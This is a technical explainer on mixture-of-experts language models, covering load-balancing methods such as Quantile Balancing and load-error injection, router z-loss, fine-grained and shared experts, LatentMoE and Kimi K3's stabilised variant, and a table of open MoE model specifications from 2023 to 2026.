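A bias can be understood as a penalty on a popular expert's score. With the right penalties, sending each token to its highest-scoring experts produces the best balanced assignment, described in the previous section. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) interprets DeepSeek's rule as a search for these penalties that takes one step per batch.

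苏剑林 showed how to calculate the prices instead of searching for them. With m tokens and n experts, each expert should get q = mk/n tokens. For every token t, let the cutoff cₜ be the (k+1)-th highest biased score, which an expert has to beat to be among the top k. Expert j's margin on the token is sₜⱼ − cₜ, and a bias raises or lowers all of its margins by the same amount. If the cutoffs stay fixed, the best bias for expert j is the one that minimises

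Σ max(0, sₜⱼ − cₜ + bⱼ) − q × bⱼ, summed over all tokens t

Raising bⱼ slightly changes the sum at a rate equal to the number of tokens whose adjusted margin is above zero, and changes the last term at a rate of −q. The minimum is therefore where exactly q tokens are above zero, which gives

bⱼ = −(the (q+1)-th largest margin of expert j)

Since q is a fixed fraction k/n of all tokens, this margin is a quantile of the expert's margins, which is why the method is called Quantile Balancing. It has no step size to tune.

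Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this method to balance 896 routed experts per layer, of which it selects 16. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes an illustration from Moonshot with eight tokens and four experts, in which loads of 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 2, 2 and 2. These scores, made up for the purpose, produce the same change with one expert per token:

| Token | Score A | Score B | Score C | Score D | Cutoff | Expert before | Expert after |
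|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | A | D |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | A | D |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 5 | B | B |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | B | B |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 | B | C |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 | C | C |

All biases start at zero, so each token's cutoff is its second-highest score. The target is two tokens per expert, so each expert's bias is minus its third-largest margin. Expert A's largest margins are 5, 4 and 2, so its bias is −2. Expert B's are 4, 3 and 1, so its bias is −1. Expert C's are 4, 0 and −2, and expert D's are 0, 0 and −2, so both get +2. With these biases, token 3 scores 4, 1, 3 and 7 and moves from A to D. Token 4 also moves to D, and token 7 moves from B to C. The tokens that move are those whose original top-scoring expert had the smallest lead.

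In real training the result is less exact because the new biases apply to the next batch, which has different tokens, and because changing all the biases at once shifts the cutoffs. K3's software therefore recalculates the biases at every step, starting from the previous ones, and freezes them when training ends. 苏剑林 found that the method quickly balanced even a model's first expert layer, which is often hard to balance, but usually had no significant advantage in layers where the fixed-step rule already worked.

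Finding an exact quantile among millions of margins on many chips is also resource-intensive. K3 approximates it, according to codepointer. Each chip sorts its margins into a few hundred bins per expert, the chips add up their counts, and the software reads the quantile from the totals to within one bin's width.

### Exact quantiles and local corrections

*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficient way to compute the exact quantile in two passes. In the first pass, the chips count how many of the 16-bit margins have each of the 256 possible values of the upper eight bits, which shows the range that contains the quantile. The second pass counts the values of the lower eight bits within that range. For a model with 48 expert layers and 256 experts in each, the chips share only 24 mebibytes of counts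 per step, however many tokens the batch contains.

The team at the German company Aleph Alpha also addressed balance within micro-batches, where a single bias per expert can't help because it is the same for every micro-batch. Their method, load-error injection, adds a term to the gradient of each router score:

gradient of sₜᵢ ← gradient of sₜᵢ + η × (load of expert i / average load − 1)

An expert with three times the average load in the micro-batch gets a correction of +2η on all of its scores, which lowers them, and an idle expert gets −η, which raises them. Unlike the gradient of the auxiliary loss, this correction does not depend on the router's probabilities or on the loads of other experts. Both kinds of correction, when unbounded, made attention scores grow out of control, so the team added normalised versions with a bound.

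The models had 7.5 billion total parameters, with 0.5 billion active, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Bits per byte is the prediction loss per byte of text, averaged here over six benchmarks, and lower is better.

| Balancing method | MaxVio, global batch | MaxVio, micro-batch | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles averaged over chips | 0.92 | 5.96 | 0.678 |
| Exact quantile | 0.74 | 5.38 | 0.657 |
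| Exact quantile + auxiliary loss | 0.71 | 4.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact quantile + normalised auxiliary loss | 0.74 | 4.30 | 0.676 |
| Exact quantile + load-error injection | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.676 |
| Exact quantile + normalised injection | 0.60 | 3.52 | 0.672 |

Exact quantiles did better than averaged ones in every comparison. Adding load-error injection made micro-batches much more even, but exact quantiles without it gave the best predictions, which suggests that forcing balance within small batches makes predictions worse.

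Longer runs on 500 billion tokens gave less clear results. As the strength of the normalised injection rose from zero through three higher settings, MaxVio within micro-batches fell from 5.14 to 4.68, 4.15 and 3.54. Average accuracy on four benchmarks went from 48.3% to 50.5%, 48.6% and 48.0%. Each setting had only one run, so the accuracy gain at the weakest nonzero setting may be chance. Neitemeier and colleagues measured loads but not training speed, so how much time more even micro-batches save is unknown.

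K3 handles the same problem by moving experts instead of tokens. According to Neurohive, K3's training software places extra copies of some experts on other chips so that every chip gets exactly the same number of tokens. The router can then send a micro-batch of code to a handful of experts without delaying the rest of the cluster.

### How the methods compare

*ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the main methods on one architecture and proposed a rule that makes the bias correction proportional to the error. The error for expert i, eᵢ, is the average load minus the expert's load, all divided by the average load. The rule adds 0.006 × eᵢ to the expert's bias, plus a further correction when the imbalance is getting worse. For an expert with 20 times the average load, the proportional term alone changes the bias by −0.114, compared with −0.001 under DeepSeek's rule.

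The models had 18.9 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, and were trained on 120 billion tokens. Peak MaxVio is the highest value in any layer at any step, and final MaxVio is the average over the last 1,000 steps.

| Method | Loss, 10 experts per token | Peak MaxVio, 10 experts | Loss, 3 experts per token | Peak MaxVio, 3 experts | Final MaxVio, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 1.718 | 16.4 | 1.753 | 70.8 | 1.48 |
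| DeepSeek's bias | 1.712 | 69.1 | 1.743 | 211.2 | 0.73 |
| Quantile Balancing | 1.713 | 10.1 | 1.743 | 31.1 | 0.81 |
| ID Balancing | 1.712 | 8.4 | 1.743 | 15.3 | 0.70 |

With three experts per token, a MaxVio of 211 means that one expert in one layer got 83% of all tokens. DeepSeek's fixed steps were too small to prevent this early in training, but the loads later evened out, and the final loss was as low as with any other method. The brief imbalance evidently did little lasting harm to predictions, though it could slow training or exhaust a chip's memory.

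Models trained with any of the three bias methods had a loss about 0.005 to 0.010 lower than those trained with the auxiliary loss. This supports DeepSeek's finding with evidence from larger models and a different company, Alibaba. The auxiliary loss may have been at a disadvantage, because the only other weights Jin and colleagues tried for it were higher, and they tried those in a separate test with a faster learning rate. In that test Quantile Balancing had the most even loads, with a final MaxVio of 0.50, compared with 0.64 for ID Balancing, 1.38 for DeepSeek's bias and 3.14 for the auxiliary loss.

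The balancing methods differed little on practical tasks. After training on 560 billion tokens, models with 69.9 billion parameters averaged 58.1 on nine benchmarks with the auxiliary loss, 58.5 with DeepSeek's bias, 58.6 with Quantile Balancing and 58.7 with ID Balancing. Among the bias methods, more even loads therefore matter mainly for speed and memory.

The load still needs balancing when developers train a finished model further on new data. DeepSeek freezes the biases at that stage. In Jin and colleagues' model, which uses ten of 768 experts per token, freezing the biases left MaxVio between 6 and 7, and the least-used experts got only about 5% of the average load. Bias updates a thousandth of the normal size lowered MaxVio to 1.4 and kept the loss within 0.001 of the frozen version.

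### Large router scores and the z-loss

Even with balanced loads, training can fail because numbers inside the model grow too large. The router is especially sensitive because its softmax raises e to the power of each score. To save time and memory, most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant digits. Between 128 and 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1 apart, so rounding can shift a score in that range by up to 0.5 and change its exponential by a factor of up to 1.65.

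Fedus and colleagues saw the effect in a model with 32 experts. The model diverged when trained entirely in bfloat16, with a loss of 3.78 early in training, compared with 1.72 in the 32-bit format. Using 32 bits only for the calculations inside the router brought the loss back to 1.72 and kept the bfloat16 speed of 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 when the whole model used 32 bits.

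The router z-loss, which Zoph and colleagues introduced with ST-MoE, keeps the scores themselves small. For each token it adds

L_z = 0.001 × (ln Σ e^sᵢ)²

where sᵢ are the raw scores of all the experts, and the software averages the result over the batch. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the logarithm is 2.44 and the penalty is 0.006. Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but raises the penalty to 0.155. Without the z-loss, nothing in the softmax stops all the scores from drifting upwards together. Zoph and colleagues found that other remedies, such as adding noise or limiting the size of weight updates, also made training more stable but worsened predictions, while the z-loss did not. The open model OLMoE, which Contextual AI helped develop, used both a z-loss and a load-balancing loss.

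### Loss spikes in DeepSeek-V4

Balanced routing was not enough to keep training stable at DeepSeek-V4's scale. Returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped jumps in the loss only temporarily. DeepSeek therefore dealt separately with the extreme values in the expert layers and with the routing that seemed to make them worse.

Anticipatory Routing delays the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. Normally, each training step changes both at once. An unusual update alters the tokens' vectors, which changes the selection of experts, and the new selection affects the next update. Anticipatory Routing selects experts using the weights from Δt steps earlier, so a sudden change in the network can't affect routing until Δt steps later.

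Keeping two sets of weights would take a lot of memory, so the software loads the data for step t early, at step t − Δt. It runs a forward pass with the current weights, stores the selected experts and uses them at step t. A forward pass accounts for about a third of a normal training step's computation, so the extra pass would by itself add about 33%. DeepSeek limited the extra time to about 20% by overlapping the pass with other work. When the loss jumps, the software rolls training back a short way and then turns the method on. The method is active only for limited periods, so its overall overhead is negligible.

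Clamping limits extreme values directly. Inside an expert, each entry of the vector Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) is the product of two numbers, so it can be very large even when both are only moderately large. DeepSeek limits the entries of W_up x to between −10 and 10 and those of W_gate x to at most 10, so no entry of the product can exceed 100 in magnitude. Kimi K3 has the same limit of 100 but enforces it with a smooth function that never cuts off the gradient completely.

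DeepSeek reports that both techniques kept training stable without harming the models' performance, but says it doesn't fully understand why they work. Its evidence comes from two very expensive training runs, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. Both used clamping throughout, so neither shows how a model of that size would have trained without it.

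## Why do newer models use many small experts?

In GShard and Switch Transformer, each expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Most newer open models use smaller experts and select more of them for each token. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested this design at DeepSeek in *DeepSeekMoE*. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* lists later DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models that adopted it.

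### Splitting the experts

Dai and colleagues saw two problems in layers with only 8 or 16 large experts. Each expert receives tokens on many unrelated subjects and has to store knowledge about all of them in one set of weights. Experts also need some of the same general knowledge, so several learn it separately, which wastes parameters. Smaller experts are meant to solve the first problem, and shared experts the second.

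An expert can be split into smaller ones without changing what it can compute, because its output is the sum of contributions from its inner units. Dividing those units into m groups gives m small experts whose outputs add up to that of the original. DeepSeekMoE splits each of N experts into m parts and selects mK parts for each token instead of K whole experts. The total parameters and the experts' computation stay the same, but the parts of an expert no longer have to run together.

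A router that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four smaller ones and the router selects 8 of the resulting 64, it has 4,426,165,368 possible combinations.

The 4.4 billion possible combinations are not evidence by themselves that the layer is better, because they all draw on the same 64 experts and the layer can't store any more than before. A random table that assigned eight experts to each token would have just as many possible combinations. Dai and colleagues trained their test models on 100 billion tokens, which is only about 23 tokens per combination. A better argument is that the fine-grained layer can produce the same output as the coarse one by always selecting the four parts of an original expert together. The best possible fine-grained layer is therefore at least as good, but only experiments can show whether training finds a better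 one.

Granularity measures how finely a layer is divided into experts. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) defines it as the inner width of a standard feed-forward network divided by that of an expert, so experts a quarter as wide as the standard network give a granularity of 4. Jha and colleagues use the inverse, which is 1/4 in this case.

### DeepSeek's experiments

The test models have nine layers and a width of 1,280. All the sparse models in the table have about 2 billion parameters, except the one with larger experts. The last two columns give each model's loss on the Pile (a public text collection) and its score on TriviaQA's factual questions.

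| Model | Experts used per token | FLOPs per 2,000 tokens (trillions) | Loss | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Switch | 1 of 16 | 2.9 | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| GShard, experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared, 7 of 63 routed | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| All 16 large experts active | 16 of 16 | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

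GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE's loss. DeepSeekMoE's loss was also within 0.002 of that of a model that ran all 16 large experts on every token, and it used less than a fifth of the FLOPs. In models this small, running every expert on every token would hardly have helped.

DeepSeekMoE differs from GShard in two ways, so Dai and colleagues introduced the changes one at a time. Turning one of GShard's 16 experts into a shared expert improved most benchmark scores. Splitting the experts in two and then in four raised overall performance further each time, with total and active parameters unchanged. A separate model with one shared expert and three routed experts per token used half the usual active expert parameters and still beat GShard.

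DeepSeek then trained a model with 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, on the same 2 trillion tokens as its dense 7-billion-parameter model. The sparse model needed 40% as many FLOPs and had similar results overall. It scored higher on TriviaQA (64.8 against 59.7) but lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects (45.0 against 48.2).

### Shared experts

A shared expert bypasses the router, so the output of the layer becomes

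y = Σ Eⱼ(x) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x) over the selected routed experts

If the shared expert learns knowledge useful for all tokens, the routed experts can use their parameters for other things. Dai and colleagues tested their trained model's reliance on its shared expert by switching it off and running an eighth routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, higher than the dense model's. But this model had learned with its shared expert always on. A model trained without one might have stored the same knowledge elsewhere, so the GShard comparison is better evidence.

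One shared expert seems to be enough. With 64 experts, Dai and colleagues measured a loss of 1.808 with one shared expert, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that a small shared portion usually gave the lowest loss, and suggests one shared expert as a rule of thumb. In *MoE-ViE* (2026), an image model with 32 experts generally did better with one shared expert than with none, but scored lower with four than with one on every test shown. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), which trained models on mathematics problems, a shared expert helped on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but made little difference on two other tests and sometimes slightly lowered the score.

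According to a theoretical analysis by He and colleagues, a shared expert helps only if it is better suited than the routed experts to the pattern common to all inputs. It doesn't need to be simpler than they are.

One argument against shared experts is that they leave the router one fewer choice. Selecting 7 of 63 experts instead of 8 of 64 leaves 553 million combinations, an eighth as many, but the number of combinations is as weak an argument here as it was for splitting. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes a stronger case. In its tests, the outputs of models with two shared experts varied less when different routed experts ran, because the shared experts dominated the sum. Trying other experts then changes the output less, so it is harder for training to discover better routes. However, less variation does not by itself mean worse predictions, and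 some of it would be expected if the redundancy argument is right.

Developers still disagree about how many shared experts to use, if any. OLMoE and Qwen3 have none. DeepSeek-V4 has one per layer, as does the 688-billion-parameter model that the Korean company SK Telecom describes in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K3 has two.

Tokens also don't have to travel between chips to reach shared experts, because each chip can keep its own copy. In *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software for running Kimi K3, the chips can compute the shared experts while tokens travel to the routed ones.

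### What small experts cost

Splitting experts into smaller ones leaves their total FLOPs unchanged but makes the computation harder to run efficiently. Each small expert receives as many tokens as a large one did, because the number of experts and the number selected for each token grow by the same factor, m. But it does only 1/m as much work on each token, in narrower matrix multiplications that may not keep a chip fully busy. For this reason, Dai and colleagues did not make the experts in their 16-billion-parameter model smaller than a quarter of a standard feed-forward network.

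The router's matrix also grows with the number of experts, though even in DeepSeek-V4-Pro its share of the work is tiny.

Traffic between chips is a bigger problem. Every selected expert receives the token's whole vector, however small the expert is. If each expert is on a different chip, sending a token to eight experts transmits four times as many numbers as sending it to two. Shazeer and colleagues observed in 2017 that computation per transmitted number is proportional to an expert's inner width, so halving that width doubles the communication needed per unit of computation.

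*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared communication and computation time for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which selects eight of 128 experts per layer, on 64 recent NVIDIA chips. It estimated that communication would take about nine times as long as computation at peak arithmetic speed. The paper's formula counts only one of each expert's three matrices, and counting all three lowers the ratio to about three.

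### How small should experts be?

In most experiments, loss falls as experts get smaller, up to a point, and then rises. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) varied the number of experts while keeping total and active parameters roughly fixed. The table shows how far each model's loss was above the best in its column.

| Experts selected | 8 layers, width 384 | 18 layers, width 1,024 |
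|---|---|---|
| 4 of 64 | 0.70% | 1.04% |
| 8 of 128 | 0.48% | 0% |
| 16 of 256 | 0% | 0.29% |
| 32 of 512 | 0.21% | 0.58% |

Selecting 32 experts was worse than selecting 16 at both sizes. The differences are small, so a developer could accept a slightly coarser design to reduce traffic.

Selecting a single large expert also did poorly in *DivMoE* (2026), which converts dense models into sparse ones. With Qwen3-1.7B as the base, the version using one of four experts started with the lowest training loss but had the highest after 150 billion tokens: 1.65, compared with 1.54 for four of 16 experts and 1.49 for two of eight. *DOT-MoE* (2026), which presents another conversion method, tested between 16 and 256 experts and found that gains levelled off once the experts became very small.

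Studies disagree about the best granularity, partly because they measure it differently. *Towards Greater Leverage* found the lowest loss at a granularity of about 12 across a wide range of training budgets. It appears to define granularity as twice the model's width divided by an expert's inner width, because *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same scale and gets 7 for a model width of 7,168 and an expert inner width of 2,048. On that scale, 12 means an expert's inner width is a sixth of the model's width.

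*Slicing and Dicing* recommends considerably larger experts. Based on more than 2,000 trained models with up to 6.6 billion parameters, it advises adding more experts while keeping each at about a quarter of the dense network's inner width. *DECO* (2026), a design for phones and other local devices, instead supports smaller experts. It consistently matched a dense model only when an expert's inner width was less than a fifteenth of the model's width. With larger experts, its results fluctuated around those of the dense model.

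Large models tend to have lower granularity, meaning larger experts, than the optimum in *Towards Greater Leverage*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have a granularity of 4.7 by the paper's definition. SK Telecom chose 7 for A.X K1 because real expert loads are never perfectly even, and the paper had found that uneven loads shift the optimum towards larger experts.

### LatentMoE

Splitting an expert reduces its inner width but not the width of the vector it receives, so traffic grows with the number of selected experts. NVIDIA's LatentMoE shortens the vector instead. One token passes through the layer like this:

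1. The router scores every expert using the token's full vector, of width d.
2. A matrix that all the routed experts share projects the vector down to a smaller width, ℓ.
3. The software sends the short vector to the selected experts.
4. Each expert takes in ℓ numbers, expands them to its inner width and returns ℓ numbers.
5. The layer adds up the outputs according to their weights, and a second matrix projects the sum back to width d.
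6. Shared experts process the full vector separately, and their output joins the result.

If ℓ is a quarter of d, each expert has a quarter of the parameters and receives a quarter of the data. The layer can then hold four times as many experts and select about four times as many, with the same storage and traffic. The table applies this to NVIDIA's test models, which have a width of 4,096 and two matrices per expert instead of three. The middle column shows a hypothetical layer with ordinary splitting.

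| Per layer | Standard | Experts split in four | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Selected per token | 6 | 24 | 22 |
| Width of the vector sent | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Numbers sent per token | 24,576 | 98,304 | 22,528 |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,688 | 672 | 2,688 |
| Inner units used per token | 16,128 | 16,128 | 59,136 |
| Routed parameters used per token (millions) | 132 | 132 | 121 |

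Compared with ordinary splitting, LatentMoE sends less than a quarter as many numbers and uses almost four times as many inner units. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists 22 selected experts rather than 24. Leaving out two experts removes 11 million active parameters per layer, which roughly offsets the 8.4 million in the two projection matrices and the extra 1.6 million in the larger router.

The disadvantage is that the routed experts see only a compressed version of the token. In a 16-billion-parameter model, Elango and colleagues found that they could shorten the token's vector down to a quarter of its original width without raising the loss, provided they added experts to compensate. Without the extra experts, shortening it to a quarter clearly raised the loss.

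The largest test of LatentMoE used models with 73 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Most of the models' sequence layers are Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. One version of LatentMoE kept the standard six experts per token to save computation, and the other used 22.

| | Standard | LatentMoE, 6 selected | LatentMoE, 22 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 8.09 | 5.91 | 8.02 |
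| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 48.3 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| MMLU | 70.1 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| Code | 52.0 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| Common sense | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.1 |

With the same number of active parameters, LatentMoE scored higher than the standard model in every category. The version with six experts used 27% fewer active parameters and was slightly worse than the standard model at mathematics and common sense. Models with 95 billion parameters and ordinary attention showed a similar pattern. The training settings in that comparison had been tuned for the standard model, so they should not have favoured LatentMoE.

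On two H100 chips, LatentMoE with 22 experts generated 12% fewer tokens per second than the standard model for a single request and 6% fewer for 128 simultaneous requests, with small gains at some loads in between. Elango and colleagues simulated a trillion-parameter model and estimated that a standard model of equal quality would be 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. This estimate is much less certain than the measurements because it assumes that a standard model would need 35% more parameters to match LatentMoE, a figure based on MMLU scores from a family of dense models.

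NVIDIA uses LatentMoE in Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, tests a version that halves the length of the vector and selects 16 of 256 experts instead of 8 of 128. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* extends the idea by giving each token several short vectors, each with its own router and set of experts.

### Kimi K3's version

Kimi K3 also halves the vector it sends to each routed expert, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. Its router selects 16 of 896 experts, while the earlier Kimi K2.5 selected 8 of 384, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Sending 16 half-width vectors takes as much traffic as sending eight full-width ones. Each routed expert has an inner width of 3,072 and 33 million parameters, half as many as it would need for full-width vectors. The two projection matrices that convert between the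 vector widths add 51 million parameters per layer, about 7% of the feed-forward parameters that each token uses.

LatentMoE's projections lengthen the path through the routed experts. A vector passes through four matrix multiplications in a row, instead of the two in an ordinary expert, and each can enlarge its values further. Neurohive reports that these values started to grow uncontrollably at K3's scale. Moonshot AI added two safeguards and calls the result Stable LatentMoE.

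The first is a normalisation step, RMSNorm, between the weighted sum of the experts' outputs and the final projection. If r is that sum, the layer computes

routed output = W_up-projection × (w ⊙ r / √(mean of r² + ε))

where w is a learned weight for each entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the experts' outputs became ten times larger, r would too, but the normalised vector would barely change. Large values in the experts therefore can't pass through to the rest of the model at full size.

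The second safeguard is the smooth limit inside each expert mentioned in the previous section. In place of the usual product Swish(g) × u, where g and u are entries of W_gate x and W_up x, K3 uses the SiTU function, which Li and colleagues give as

4 tanh(g/4) × σ(g) × 25 tanh(u/25)

tanh(z) is close to z for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. When g = 2 and u = 3, the usual product is 5.3 and SiTU gives 4.9. When both are 40, the usual product is 1,600 and SiTU gives 92, which is below its limit of 4 × 25 = 100.

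Kimi K3's benefit from Stable LatentMoE alone is unknown. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but that figure also includes the effects of new attention layers, new connections between layers, and changes to the training method and data.

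## How are today's open mixture-of-experts models built?

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so outsiders can see its expert counts and layer sizes even if the developer keeps its training data secret. The current line of open mixture-of-experts models began with Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023.

### Mixtral and Llama 2 70B

Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with Llama 2 70B, a dense model that Meta had released five months earlier. Mixtral uses 13 billion parameters per token, less than a fifth as many as Llama 2 70B. It has 47 billion parameters in total, so it also needs about a third less memory.

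| Test | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 29.3 | 40.2 |

Mixtral scored higher on nine of the twelve tests in the full comparison, with its largest leads in mathematics and code.

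The experts probably explain only part of this. Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company with the same width and number of layers as Mixtral, had already scored 62.5 on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 2 13B scored 55.6. Mistral AI evidently had better data or training methods than Meta before it added any experts. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, but Mistral AI did not publish the figure for Mixtral, so the two models' training compute can't be compared.

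### From eight experts to hundreds

DeepSeek moved to much sparser models within a year. DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) selects six of 160 routed experts, and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) selects eight of 256. OLMoE, which the Allen Institute for AI released between the two, is far smaller, but its developers also published the training data, code and logs.

Several large companies released open mixture-of-experts models in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 models send each token to one routed expert and one shared expert. Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models select eight of 128 experts per token and, unlike the company's earlier ones, have no shared experts. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, its first open language models since GPT-2, also use mixture-of-experts layers.

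Moonshot AI based Kimi K2, its first trillion-parameter model, on DeepSeek-V3's design. According to the report *Kimi K2* (2025), both models have 61 layers and select eight experts per token, but K2 has 384 routed experts per layer instead of 256. K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and 13% fewer active ones. The active count fell mainly because Moonshot AI cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. In its tests, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2%, but would have increased the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83%.

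LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in 2025, uses more computation for some tokens than others. Each expert layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 empty ones that return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 of the 768 for each token, so a token that gets more empty experts needs less computation. Active parameters per token range from 18.6 to 31.3 billion and average about 27 billion.

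### Specifications, 2023 to 2026

Parameter counts in the table are in billions. Most of the figures come from the developers' own reports and model cards. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) give no expert counts, so those cells have dashes. The date for Kimi K3 is when the model was announced. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the release of its weights to 26 July, ten days later.

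| Model | Released | Total | Active | Activation ratio | Routed experts | Selected | Shared | First layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 47 | 13 | 28% | 8 | 2 | 0 | Experts |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% | 160 | 6 | 2 | 1 dense |
| OLMoE | Sep 2024 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 19% | 64 | 8 | 0 | Experts |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3 dense |
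| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 109 | 17 | 16% | 16 | 1 | 1 | Experts |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 400 | 17 | 4.3% | 128 | 1 | 1 | Every second layer dense |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% | 128 | 8 | 0 | Experts |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% | 384 | 8 | 1 | 1 dense |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% | 128 | 4 | 0 | Experts |
| LongCat-Flash | Sep 2025 | 560 | about 27 | 4.8% | 512, plus 256 empty | 12 | 0 | Dense networks and experts in every layer |
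| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 384 | 6 | 1 | Experts, 3 layers hash-routed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% | 256 | 6 | 1 | Experts, 3 layers hash-routed |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2,780 | 104 | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1 dense |
| A.X K2 | Aug 2026 | 688 | 33 | 4.8% | 256 | 8 | 1 | 1 dense |
| Muse Spark Open | Oct 2026 | 816 | 42 | 5.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Oct 2026 | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | – | – | – | – |
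| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | Nov 2026 | 376 | 23.6 | 6.3% | 192 | 8 | 1 | 3 dense |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | Nov 2026 | 36 | 4.7 | 13% | 100 | 8 | 1 | 3 dense |

The three models with "K2" in their names are unrelated. Kimi K2 comes from Moonshot AI in China, A.X K2 from SK Telecom in South Korea, and K2-Horizon from the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi. The K2-Horizon counts leave out the input table and output matrix, which changes the ratios very little.

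Activation ratios fell from 28% in Mixtral to between 3 and 5% in the models with a trillion parameters or more. Most of that drop came in the first year, with DeepSeek-V3 reaching 5.5% by the end of 2024. Kimi K2 has the lowest ratio in the table, at 3.1%. Since DeepSeek-V3, the largest models have changed mainly in size, with total parameters rising about fourfold by Kimi K3.

Smaller models tend to use a larger share of their parameters per token, 13% in the smaller K2-Horizon model and 19% in OLMoE. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* describes one exception, a model that selects four of 128 experts and uses 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters, or 5.5%. Its predecessor, Mistral Small 3, was a dense model with 24 billion parameters, so the new one stores five times as many parameters but uses about a quarter as many per token.

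A model can have very sparse expert layers without having the lowest activation ratio. Llama 4 Maverick selects one of 128 routed experts, the highest sparsity in the table, but several models have a lower activation ratio because half of Maverick's layers are dense and every token also uses the shared experts and attention.

Active parameters are also a poor guide to computation when a text is very long, because most of the computation then goes into comparing tokens with each other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters than the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion). But according to DeepSeek, V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 on a text of a million tokens, because of a new attention design.

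### Why Kimi K3 uses more parameters per token

Kimi K3 uses 3.2 times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2 but has only 2.7 times as many in total. It therefore activates a larger share of its parameters, 3.7% instead of 3.1%, even though its expert layers are sparser, with a sparsity of 56 instead of 48.

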